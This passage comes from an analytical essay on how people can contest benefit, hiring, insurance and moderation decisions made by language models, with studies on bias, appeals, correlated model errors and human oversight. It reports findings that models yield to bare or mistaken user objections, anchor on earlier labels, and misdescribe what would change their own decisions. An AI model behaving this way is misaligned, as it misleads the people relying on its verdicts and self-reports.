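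When Vohra and Ravikiran put one application under four names in a single request, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. But they gave equal ranks just as reliably when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. To avoid making the test this obvious, a challenger can have the employer run each version separately, in the original prompt.

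In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Results varied much more between configurations, which gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses. Their separate, smaller test of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it provides little evidence about small effects.

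These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out bias at any particular employer. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, whereas Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points after adding details a real employer might include. An average near zero can also hide effects that help some applicants and hurt others. Still, someone who can test only a few changes should usually start with a disputed fact and try the name later, unless they have a specific reason to suspect the name mattered.

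### Can the model name the change itself?

It would take less work to ask the model what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on this question. In one task, the models predicted whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its area and numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers collected predictions for every combination of features in their data, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

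When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To get a house above the threshold, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data in 46 percent of cases. Across all models and tasks, only about 3 percent of answers gave the smallest change that would work.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to propose one too small to reverse the result. In predictions of people's incomes, the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 97 to 36 percent. Random variation does not explain this. When Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's prediction task 50 times, 91 percent of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Models that reasoned before answering did no better.

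These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the remedy doesn't depend on improvement, because the agency can test any proposed change by rerunning the decision with it. If Hale reads in the model's output that one more letter from her doctor would have won her the claim, she should treat this as a suggestion for a counterfactual run, not as a finding.

### An error nearby

Even a well-run test can prove less than it seems to. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a model that refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly make anyone a better risk, so the model has apparently made a mistake. The mistake could be either the refusal or the approval of the larger loan, though the applicant will naturally conclude that it was the refusal.

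If a model refuses a request but would approve a larger one, and the two are so similar that they deserve the same answer, one of the answers must be wrong. This doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake could be the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which I have adjusted slightly. A lender wants to approve anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. For people whose true chance is below 50 percent, its model's estimate is twice the true figure. An applicant with a true chance of 20 percent gets an estimate of 40 percent and is correctly refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26 percent gets an estimate of 52 percent and is wrongly approved. The refused applicant has found a real error, but the error was approving the other applicant, so it shows only that the lender is too generous to people like her.

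The argument also works only if the two cases deserve the same answer, and sometimes a small difference justifies different answers. For example, a lender may properly refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone aged 18.

This objection applies when a person uses a strange result to argue that the decision was mistaken. It is much weaker against a name swap. An applicant who would have got the interview if he had been white doesn't need to prove that he was the better candidate, because his complaint is that the employer had no right to use his race.

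The other exception is a false record. Suppose Hale proves that she worked days, and the model approves her claim once her file is corrected. If the model decides correctly on accurate data, she should have been approved, and the denial was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but a deployer would struggle to reject it. If the agency said its model can't be trusted on the corrected file, Hale would have another reason to doubt the denial.

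The proof assumes one answer per file, but a language model's answer can vary between runs, so "approves" has to mean something like approving in a clear majority of runs. If correcting the error raised approvals from 30 in a hundred to 80, the result would meet that standard. A rise to 45 would show that the error mattered, but denial would still be the more common answer.

The text message from Hale's manager was never in the file. A credit-scoring program has no field for it, but a language model will read it if the agency adds it to the prompt. The agency would then be making a new decision with more evidence, not testing how the model reached the old one.

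### Which errors do counterfactuals miss?

Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better score on the test would have got him an interview. An employer could instead tell him that he would have got the job with a PhD, which might be true but gives him nothing to contest.

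Reporting every change that would reverse a decision is impractical, because a full check has to cover combinations of traits as well as single ones. Five yes-or-no traits, for example, give 31 possible changes to test.

Some errors can be recognized only with the right knowledge. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The link between diet and fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

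Counterfactuals are also a slow way to find clerical errors. If a bank has the wrong debt figure for a mortgage applicant called Aisha, it might tell her that she would have qualified with a lower debt-to-income ratio. She might then discover the error, because she knows that her ratio is already lower. But the bank might instead tell her about some other change that wouldn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote point out that it would be better to show her the record and ask whether it is right. Hale should likewise see her file before she asks for any runs.

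### Letting the person choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose that people choose which facts to change and test a limited number of changes. Behm could ask about his personality test and then about his race. This is much like the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Letting people choose stops the deployer from picking only harmless questions and uses what people know about their own circumstances.

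People contesting a decision may not know which circumstances matter. Behm, for example, might not have connected his disorder with the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes, and so would know what to ask, as a doctor does when a patient has unexplained headaches. A case worker could also help decide whether to use the questions to test the most likely explanation or spread them across several.

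For a language model, the limit should be on the number of questions, not the number of runs. Ten runs would be plenty for a credit-scoring program that always gives the same answer to the same input, but they are too few to settle even one question about Hale's claim. Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If she tests ten changes that make no difference, each at the usual 5 percent error rate, she has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one apparent effect. The agency should repeat any test that shows an effect, using fresh runs, before either side relies on the result.

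### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Deployers worry that people will learn how to manipulate the system. Huang and Grote take this seriously, partly because privileged people are usually best placed to exploit such knowledge. The worry applies more to recourse than to contesting. Hale is disputing a claim she has already filed, and she still has to prove that she worked days. She could tell other claimants which phrases help a claim, but if a phrase can win one without adding any facts, it is more important for the agency to find that out than to keep it secret.

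Trade secrets are a weaker objection to rerunning the decision. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals show how a few facts affected one decision without disclosing the algorithm or anyone else's data. With unlimited access, someone could run enough queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information, so Huang and Grote accept a limit. A few questions about one benefits claim would not let anyone copy a large language model. The agency can also run the tests itself and give Hale only the results.

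Cost is the most serious objection. If 5 percent of 100,000 claimants each test one fact, and the agency runs the original and edited files 40 times each, it needs 400,000 extra runs, or four for every original claim. The computing is probably affordable, given how little Karvonen and colleagues' experiments cost. Staff who can edit files carefully and advise claimants would cost much more.

Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without this kind of evidence, the right to contest a decision may mean nothing, and that a deployer unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote are more cautious and leave open how much cost is tolerable. I find Freiesleben and colleagues' reply convincing for unemployment benefits, where one wrong denial can leave a family unable to pay its rent, but less so for a €10 phone contract. An agency can also reduce disputes by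 letting claimants check their files before the model reads them.

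## Does an appeal bring a new judgment or another sample?

If Hale discovers her employer's false statement only after the denial, she has to appeal. *Goldberg* entitled welfare recipients to a decider who had taken no part in the first decision, but an agency that uses a language model has other ways to review a claim. It can run the same file through the same model again, add her new evidence and rerun it, switch to another model, or give the case to a person. After any of these, the agency can write to her that it has reviewed her claim and stands by its decision.

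### Another draw from the same model

Suppose the agency reruns Hale's unchanged file each time she appeals, up to twice, and pays her if any run ends in approval. Each run has a 30 percent chance of approval. The chance that the first run and both reruns end in denial is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so she has about a 66 percent chance of being paid without adding any facts.

The table compares her with two other claimants. The model would approve one of their files in 10 percent of runs and the other in 60 percent.

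| How the agency decides | 10% per run | 30% per run (Hale) | 60% per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| One run, then up to two reruns after a denial | 27% | 66% | 94% |
| Majority of five runs | 1% | 16% | 68% |
| Always the likelier verdict, however many reruns | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If Hale appeals twice, she is more likely to be paid than a claimant whose file has a 60 percent chance of approval but who accepts the first answer. Appealing improves her chances whatever the merits of her claim.

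Employers can usually appeal too. If Hale's employer may demand one final rerun after she wins, she has to win that run as well. Her overall chance then falls to 0.66 × 0.3, or about 20 percent, which is less than the 30 percent she had before anyone appealed.

The model denies this file in 70 percent of runs whether or not the employer told the truth, so neither a second denial nor an approval would show whether the first denial was correct.

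The agency could instead take the majority of five runs. Two such votes on Hale's file would disagree 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two single runs. The result is steadier, though not necessarily more accurate. Her chance of approval falls to 16 percent with five runs and to 5 percent with fifteen.

If the agency sets the model to always give the same output for the same input, an appeal without new evidence only repeats the denial. This at least treats persistent and timid claimants alike.

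### Evidence or pressure?

Hale's text message would give the model new information. But a changed answer wouldn't prove that the message's content caused the change, because models sometimes change their answers when someone merely objects.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions that another model had answered differently. In one version, a user objected to the model's answer and proposed the other model's. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. The models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's objection, even when the argument was identical. They were more likely to give way when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. They also gave way more often to casual remarks than to formal critiques, although the remarks offered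 little or no justification.

If models behave this way in appeals, Hale might win just by writing that she disagrees, and her employer might then get the decision reversed the same way. The agency can test for this by running the appeal with an objection that contains no evidence. If approvals rise as much as they did with the text message, the model is probably responding to the objection itself rather than to the evidence.

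Models can also stick to an earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model an accuracy rating for a second model and either said whether the second model agreed or withheld its answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its choice 13 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 33 percent when it couldn't. Random variation between runs accounts for some of the changes but can't easily explain the difference.

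The models nevertheless overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, the model should then be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

or 63 percent sure, and keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than this calculation allows, and more than they gave to supporting advice. A model can therefore be too stubborn when it sees its own earlier decision and too pliable when someone contradicts it. If the agency puts the denial and Hale's objection into one conversation, it invites both errors. The models in these two studies are now old, and the questions were simpler than a benefits claim, so the effects may be smaller or larger in a current system.

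Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested conditions closer to those of an appeal. They took 222 cases in which an automated system had put a marketing message in the wrong compliance category, and asked GPT-4.1 to classify the messages again. It corrected 22 percent of the errors when the prompt did not mention an earlier decision, but only 11 percent when the prompt included the earlier incorrect label. When the prompt said the case was a revision but did not give the label, it corrected 23 percent.

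A false label in the prompt could also turn right answers into wrong ones. GPT-4.1 switched to the false label on 17 of 167 other messages that it had classified correctly on its own.

The same researchers had eight models score texts, sometimes with an invented failing score from an earlier round. The failing score lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, but hardly changed the rates of two Llama models. On one writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving the top mark fell from 93 percent to almost zero. It made little difference how low the earlier score was, apparently because seeing any failing score was enough.

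Such effects may be strongest in close cases like Hale's. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) cites research on 12 models in which positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item. The shifts were largest when the model was uncertain.

Telling the model to ignore earlier results does not reliably remove their influence. The instruction prevented a loss of accuracy on messages that the original system had classified correctly. But where the original system was wrong, seeing its label still lowered the share of errors the model corrected from 30 to 23 percent, and the instruction did not reduce the bias in a scoring test. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier results out. Hale's agency should therefore add the text message to her file and start a new run without the denial or its reasoning.

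### Would a different model make the same mistake?

In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 reviewed messages that had been mislabeled by Llama-3-8B, a smaller and older model from a different company. Even when GPT-4.1 could not see Llama-3-8B's label, it chose the same wrong label for 66 percent of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models in pairs on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. An agency that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

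The overlap was larger still on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of the shared errors came from faulty questions or from questions about documents the models had not received. An appeals model that gets the same incomplete file as the first model is also missing documents it may need.

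How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two models and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly deny 20 of every 100 valid claims. If their errors are unrelated, both deny the same 4 claims, so an appeal to the second model overturns 16 of the first model's 20 wrongful denials. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both deny about 10 of the same claims, and the appeal overturns only 10. A less similar second model, with a correlation of 0.3, overturns 11. A second model that wrongly denies only 10 of every 100 valid claims overturns 13, even with a correlation of 0.4.

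Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

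Their method can also expose some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. They asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y". If two models accept both claims, each has made an error. Hale's agency could ask two models whether her change of hours was substantial and, in a separate run, whether it was not. But if both models accept the employer's statement, they will answer consistently and the check will find no error.

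Adding still more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth

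*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. Kohli gives figures of between 4.0 and 5.8 votes for human annotators, which suggests that people repeat each other's mistakes less often.

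Switching models does not correct every error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That rate, 5.2 percent, was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 is a small number to generalise from. No vote among those models could have produced a right answer to those problems. If every available model gives more weight to an employer's signed statement than to a claimant's word, Hale will lose the appeal whichever model decides it.

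Job applicants face the same problem when they try another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen people at random and independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the jobs, so error doesn't explain the whole gap, but applying to another firm clearly gave people much less of a fresh chance than an independent decision would have.

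The office that supports Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, tested whether models could do the chamber's work by giving three of them its 2025 entrance exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well enough on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but all failed the part that required a written judgment. When other models graded the judgments, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. Newer models would probably do better, but an agency still shouldn't appoint a model to hear appeals just because it did well on a knowledge test or because another model approved of its reasoning.

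### What does a person add?

The best reason to have a person decide the appeal is that people and models make different mistakes. In the appeal used in *Judge AI*, for example, sympathy for the defendant swayed federal judges but not GPT-4o (or law students). Each can catch some of the other's errors, because a person may respond to facts that a model ignores, and a model may apply rules that a person might bend. This only works if the person reaches her own view of the case.

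In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The requirement can then do harm by making a faulty tool look safe. Green would require an agency to provide evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting the tool.

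Most of the tools he considered gave officials a score or a prediction. A language model gives them a finished argument with facts and citations, which is easier to check than a bare number but also more persuasive. Still, Liu and Li's mixed results with real judges are a reason not to assume every official will defer to a draft.

The time officials spend reviewing a decision is a useful warning sign. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the consultant Bryan Driscoll cites lawsuits against health insurers over automated denials and says that doctors' reviews averaged 1.2 seconds each, which is too short for anyone to judge a medical claim.

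The rate of disagreement is harder to interpret. Fox apparently never spared a grant because he disagreed with ChatGPT, but a rate near zero could also mean that a tool is very accurate. An agency therefore needs to know how often the unchecked drafts are wrong. If 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and officials change only 2, they have signed at least 8 wrong decisions.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada's unemployment agency began working with Google in September 2023. In mid-2024, officials said a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write a ruling, while the model could produce a ruling in five minutes. They hoped to start using it that summer, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In August, the state approved a contract for about $1 million that included the 90 percent accuracy requirement.

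The launch was then delayed by more than a year and a half. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks" and that the tool had not been accurate enough to launch sooner. The expected cost had risen to $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent about $1.1 million. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that his staff had fixed the incorrect citations and overlooked documents found in testing, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

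This is hard to reconcile with what the agency said in 2025. Carl Stanfield, its chief information officer, told Route Fifty that a job that used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes", including a check of three to five minutes. Nevada DETR's award entry listed a 75 percent cut in turnaround as an achieved result. If the tool had not launched by March 2026, these figures probably came from tests or a limited trial.

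The tool also doesn't seem to deserve credit for clearing the backlog. In September 2024, only a month after the state signed the contract, Sewell said the number of waiting appeals had already fallen from more than 40,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

The tool is probably now in use, but the evidence is limited. Driscoll, writing after the March report, says the agency has rolled it out but gives no launch date or results from live cases. Without such results, nobody can say how often the tool is right or how often referees overrule it.

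The claimed time saving depends on how carefully they check the draft. The draft takes five minutes, and by 2026 the agency was allowing 10 to 30 minutes for review, so a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes instead of three hours, a saving of roughly 80 to 90 percent. But Stanfield said a very simple ruling took only about 15 minutes to write by hand, so the tool might save no time on those.

A good draft can save a referee time on finding the right statute and writing up the ruling, even if the review is careful. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services therefore went too far when she told Gizmodo that the agency would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". Her worry is better founded in complicated cases, because a hearing can last five hours and a referee cannot reread that transcript in half an hour.

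The agency's best answer is that the referee heard Hale and the employer, asked her own questions and saw the text message before the model wrote anything. If she has already made up her mind, a draft that omits the message will look wrong to her at once. But if she hears several cases a day and leaves the conclusions to the software, she may no longer remember which claimant had the message, and so may not notice that the draft omits it.

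Nevada's procedure also makes it easier to agree than to disagree. A referee who accepts the draft signs it, but one who rejects it has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigations could improve the tool, but a busy referee has a reason to avoid them. Driscoll argues that anyone who often rejects drafts will look like a bottleneck.

The 90 percent requirement has a related weakness, because it measures how often state workers agree with the tool, and the score rises if they defer to its drafts. The score would mean more if workers reached their own decisions before seeing the tool's and the agency measured how often two referees agree on the same case. If two referees agree only 85 percent of the time, a tool that matches them in 90 percent of cases would be doing well. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation at the US Department of Labor, suggested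 a similar standard. She told Gizmodo that she accepts some risk of error from both people and software, but would use such a tool only if it is at least as good as a person.

Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explained that a Nevada court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the decision containing it, a judge who disagrees may have to let the finding stand. The hearing could therefore be a claimant's last real chance to correct the facts.

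### What makes a review independent?

New evidence matters most when a model decides the appeal, since without it the same model can only produce another sample. A person can properly reverse a decision on an unchanged file if she reads it more carefully than the first decider did. In either case, the reviewer needs the evidence itself, because a reviewer who works from the model's summary can't notice a document that the model left out.

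The reviewer should also reach an answer before seeing the first one. If the reviewer is a model, the agency can submit the corrected file as if it were a new claim. A human reviewer will usually know which side lost, because people seldom appeal decisions in their favour, but she doesn't need to know why that side lost. She can write down her conclusion and a sentence of reasons, then open the denial or the model's draft and explain any difference. She has to read the denial eventually, because Hale is entitled to an answer to her objections.

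Whoever reviews an appeal must be able to reverse the decision in practice. Idaho's reviewers could raise a care budget only under a standard that nobody had defined, and NEH's acting chairman asked DOGE to spare some grants, without success. The same problem arises if an agency reruns Hale's corrected file, gets an approval and can still ignore it. The agency should decide before the rerun what result would change its decision.

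The reviewer also needs enough time to go back to the disputed evidence, and rejecting a draft shouldn't count against her. An agency can test whether she has that time by mixing drafts with known errors in with real ones and counting how many she catches. Claimants would have good reason to trust the signatures of Nevada's referees if the referees caught nine planted errors in ten, but the signatures would add little to the model's answer if they caught only two.

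## Who appeals, and is individual challenge enough?

Even a careful, independent reviewer helps only people who appeal, and most never do. The best figures come from US health insurance and from online platforms in the EU. They rarely show whether a language model, another program or a person made the original decision, so nobody can yet work out how often appeals overturn decisions made by language models.

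### Health insurance

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a 2025 survey of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance. Twenty-one percent said that in the previous year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of this group appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for his lab tests because he was worried about his credit.

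Of those who challenged a refusal to approve care in advance, 30 percent got the care approved and a quarter got approval for different care. Of those who challenged a refusal to pay for care they had already received, a third got the bill reduced or cancelled. The survey does not cover who or what made the decisions.

Insurers' records show far fewer appeals than the survey does. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of these denials, and insurers upheld 66 percent of those appealed. The difference is largely because the survey counts denials that people remember, such as a refused scan, while the records also include claims denied as duplicates or for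 missing information, which patients may never notice.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

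The appeal procedure may affect these rates. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 43 percent in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this automatic review encourages plans to consider the first appeal more carefully.

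None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by people. Medicare began its own trial of AI for approving care in six states in January 2026. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have complained of errors and delays.

### Platform moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict a user's posts or account to give reasons and let the user challenge the decision. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion such decisions in six months, 43 percent of them fully automated. Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent, according to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

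A decision labelled "fully automated" could come from a language model, an older classifier or a simple filter, and platforms do not apply the label reliably. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million decisions by eight platforms in late 2025. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions manual, even though it supposedly made them on the day users posted the content.

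Users can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which is free to use but cannot bind the platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and was able to consider about half of them. It reviewed the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default without seeing it. Counting these default decisions as reversals would raise the rate to 88 percent.

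### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

TikTok says automated systems handled 93.8 percent of its 112 million removals in the EU in late 2025, and that 97.6 percent of those automated decisions were accurate (Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). The other 2.4 percent would be about 2.5 million wrong removals. Yet Appeals Centre Europe overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed, or 49 percent.

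Both figures could be right because, as with Idaho's care budgets, people have more reason to appeal a wrong decision. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *c* the share of correct ones. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the reversal rate is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

With *e* at 2.4 percent, people would have to appeal wrong removals about 39 times as often as correct ones for the result to be 49 percent. The comparison is rough because TikTok measured its own accuracy and the centre may read the rules differently.

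The Medicare Advantage figures barely narrow the range of possible error rates. Appeals reversed about 9 percent of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. KFF also notes that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document.

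To measure the error rate, someone has to re-decide a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed. If careful reviewers found 40 errors in 400 randomly chosen denials, the error rate among all denials would probably be between 7 and 13 percent.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, concerns denials that patients allegedly almost never appeal but almost always overturn when they do. The suit is about nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to the insurance critic Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Neither Potter nor the court describes the tool as a language model.

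Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. They also allege that about 90 percent of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

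Even if both figures are accurate, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, so the first figure is not a "90% error rate", as people have called it online. But if the figures are accurate, appeals put almost no pressure on the insurer. If it denied 1,000 valid claims, about two patients would appeal, and it would avoid paying the other 998 claims.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that only contract claims remain, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. It ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether the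 company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the source code or data.

The order also cites a report in which US Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and the subsidiary that runs it. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

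### When both sides use AI

Language models make appeals much easier to write. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, offers a free tool that analyses a patient's denial letter and insurance policy, according to POZ's *AI vs. AI*. Doctors and their staff spend an average of 12 hours a week on denials, and some now have a model write the reply in minutes. One doctor asks for letters four times longer than necessary, to take up the insurer's time (GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI*). *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) suggests that a model could also borrow the wording a regulator used when it overturned a similar denial. There is little evidence yet on whether such letters win more often.

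Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, calls the result a "robotic tug-of-war". If marketplace customers appealed 3 percent of their denials, insurers would receive about 2.6 million appeals a year instead of roughly 263,000, and would probably use models to read many of them. Kim and Khashabi found that models yield more often to detailed arguments, even wrong ones, so a long generated letter might beat a short, accurate one that a patient wrote herself. If insurers then made their models harder to persuade, patients without a tool to generate letters would suffer most.

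I still think making appeals easier is an improvement, because an insurer that wrongly denies care would save less if more patients objected. But reversal rates would become even harder to interpret. Suppose 10 percent of denials are wrong, and people appeal 20 percent of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would reverse 69 percent of appeals. If software made appealing so easy that everyone did it, reviewers would reverse only 10 percent, and an insurer could present the drop as an improvement even though its decisions had not changed.

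### The case for an individual right

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that US law should let individuals contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating whole systems. They distinguish four forms of the right. It can consist of precise rules or broad standards, and it can guarantee only a procedure or also say when the person should win. For Hale, the four could look like this:

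| | Procedure only | Also says when she wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A new official must review her claim within 30 days | The agency must disregard any disputed fact that it cannot verify within 30 days |
| **Standard** | The agency must give her a meaningful chance to contest | The agency must reverse an unreasonable decision |

The GDPR's right to contest is close to the bottom left. It is flexible, but a deployer can satisfy it with a weak review. The duty to delete unverified entries from US credit reports is close to the top right, and a person can more easily tell when a company has broken it.

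The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that individual rights to an explanation are the right remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information they lack the time and expertise to use. They put more hope in measures that don't depend on each person acting, such as impact assessments and certification. The low appeal rates support their view. A right to contest offers more than an explanation because it can change the result, but it also depends on people using it.

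### A mistake in one file

An auditor who checked 400 of the agency's 100,000 claims would have a 0.4 percent chance of picking Hale's, and would probably see nothing wrong with it, because the message from her manager isn't in the file. A class action wouldn't help her either, because her employer's false statement isn't part of other claimants' cases. If language models were banned, an official would read the same statement and might believe it. Only Hale knows what is missing, so correcting this kind of error requires an individual challenge.

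### A flaw that shifts thousands of decisions

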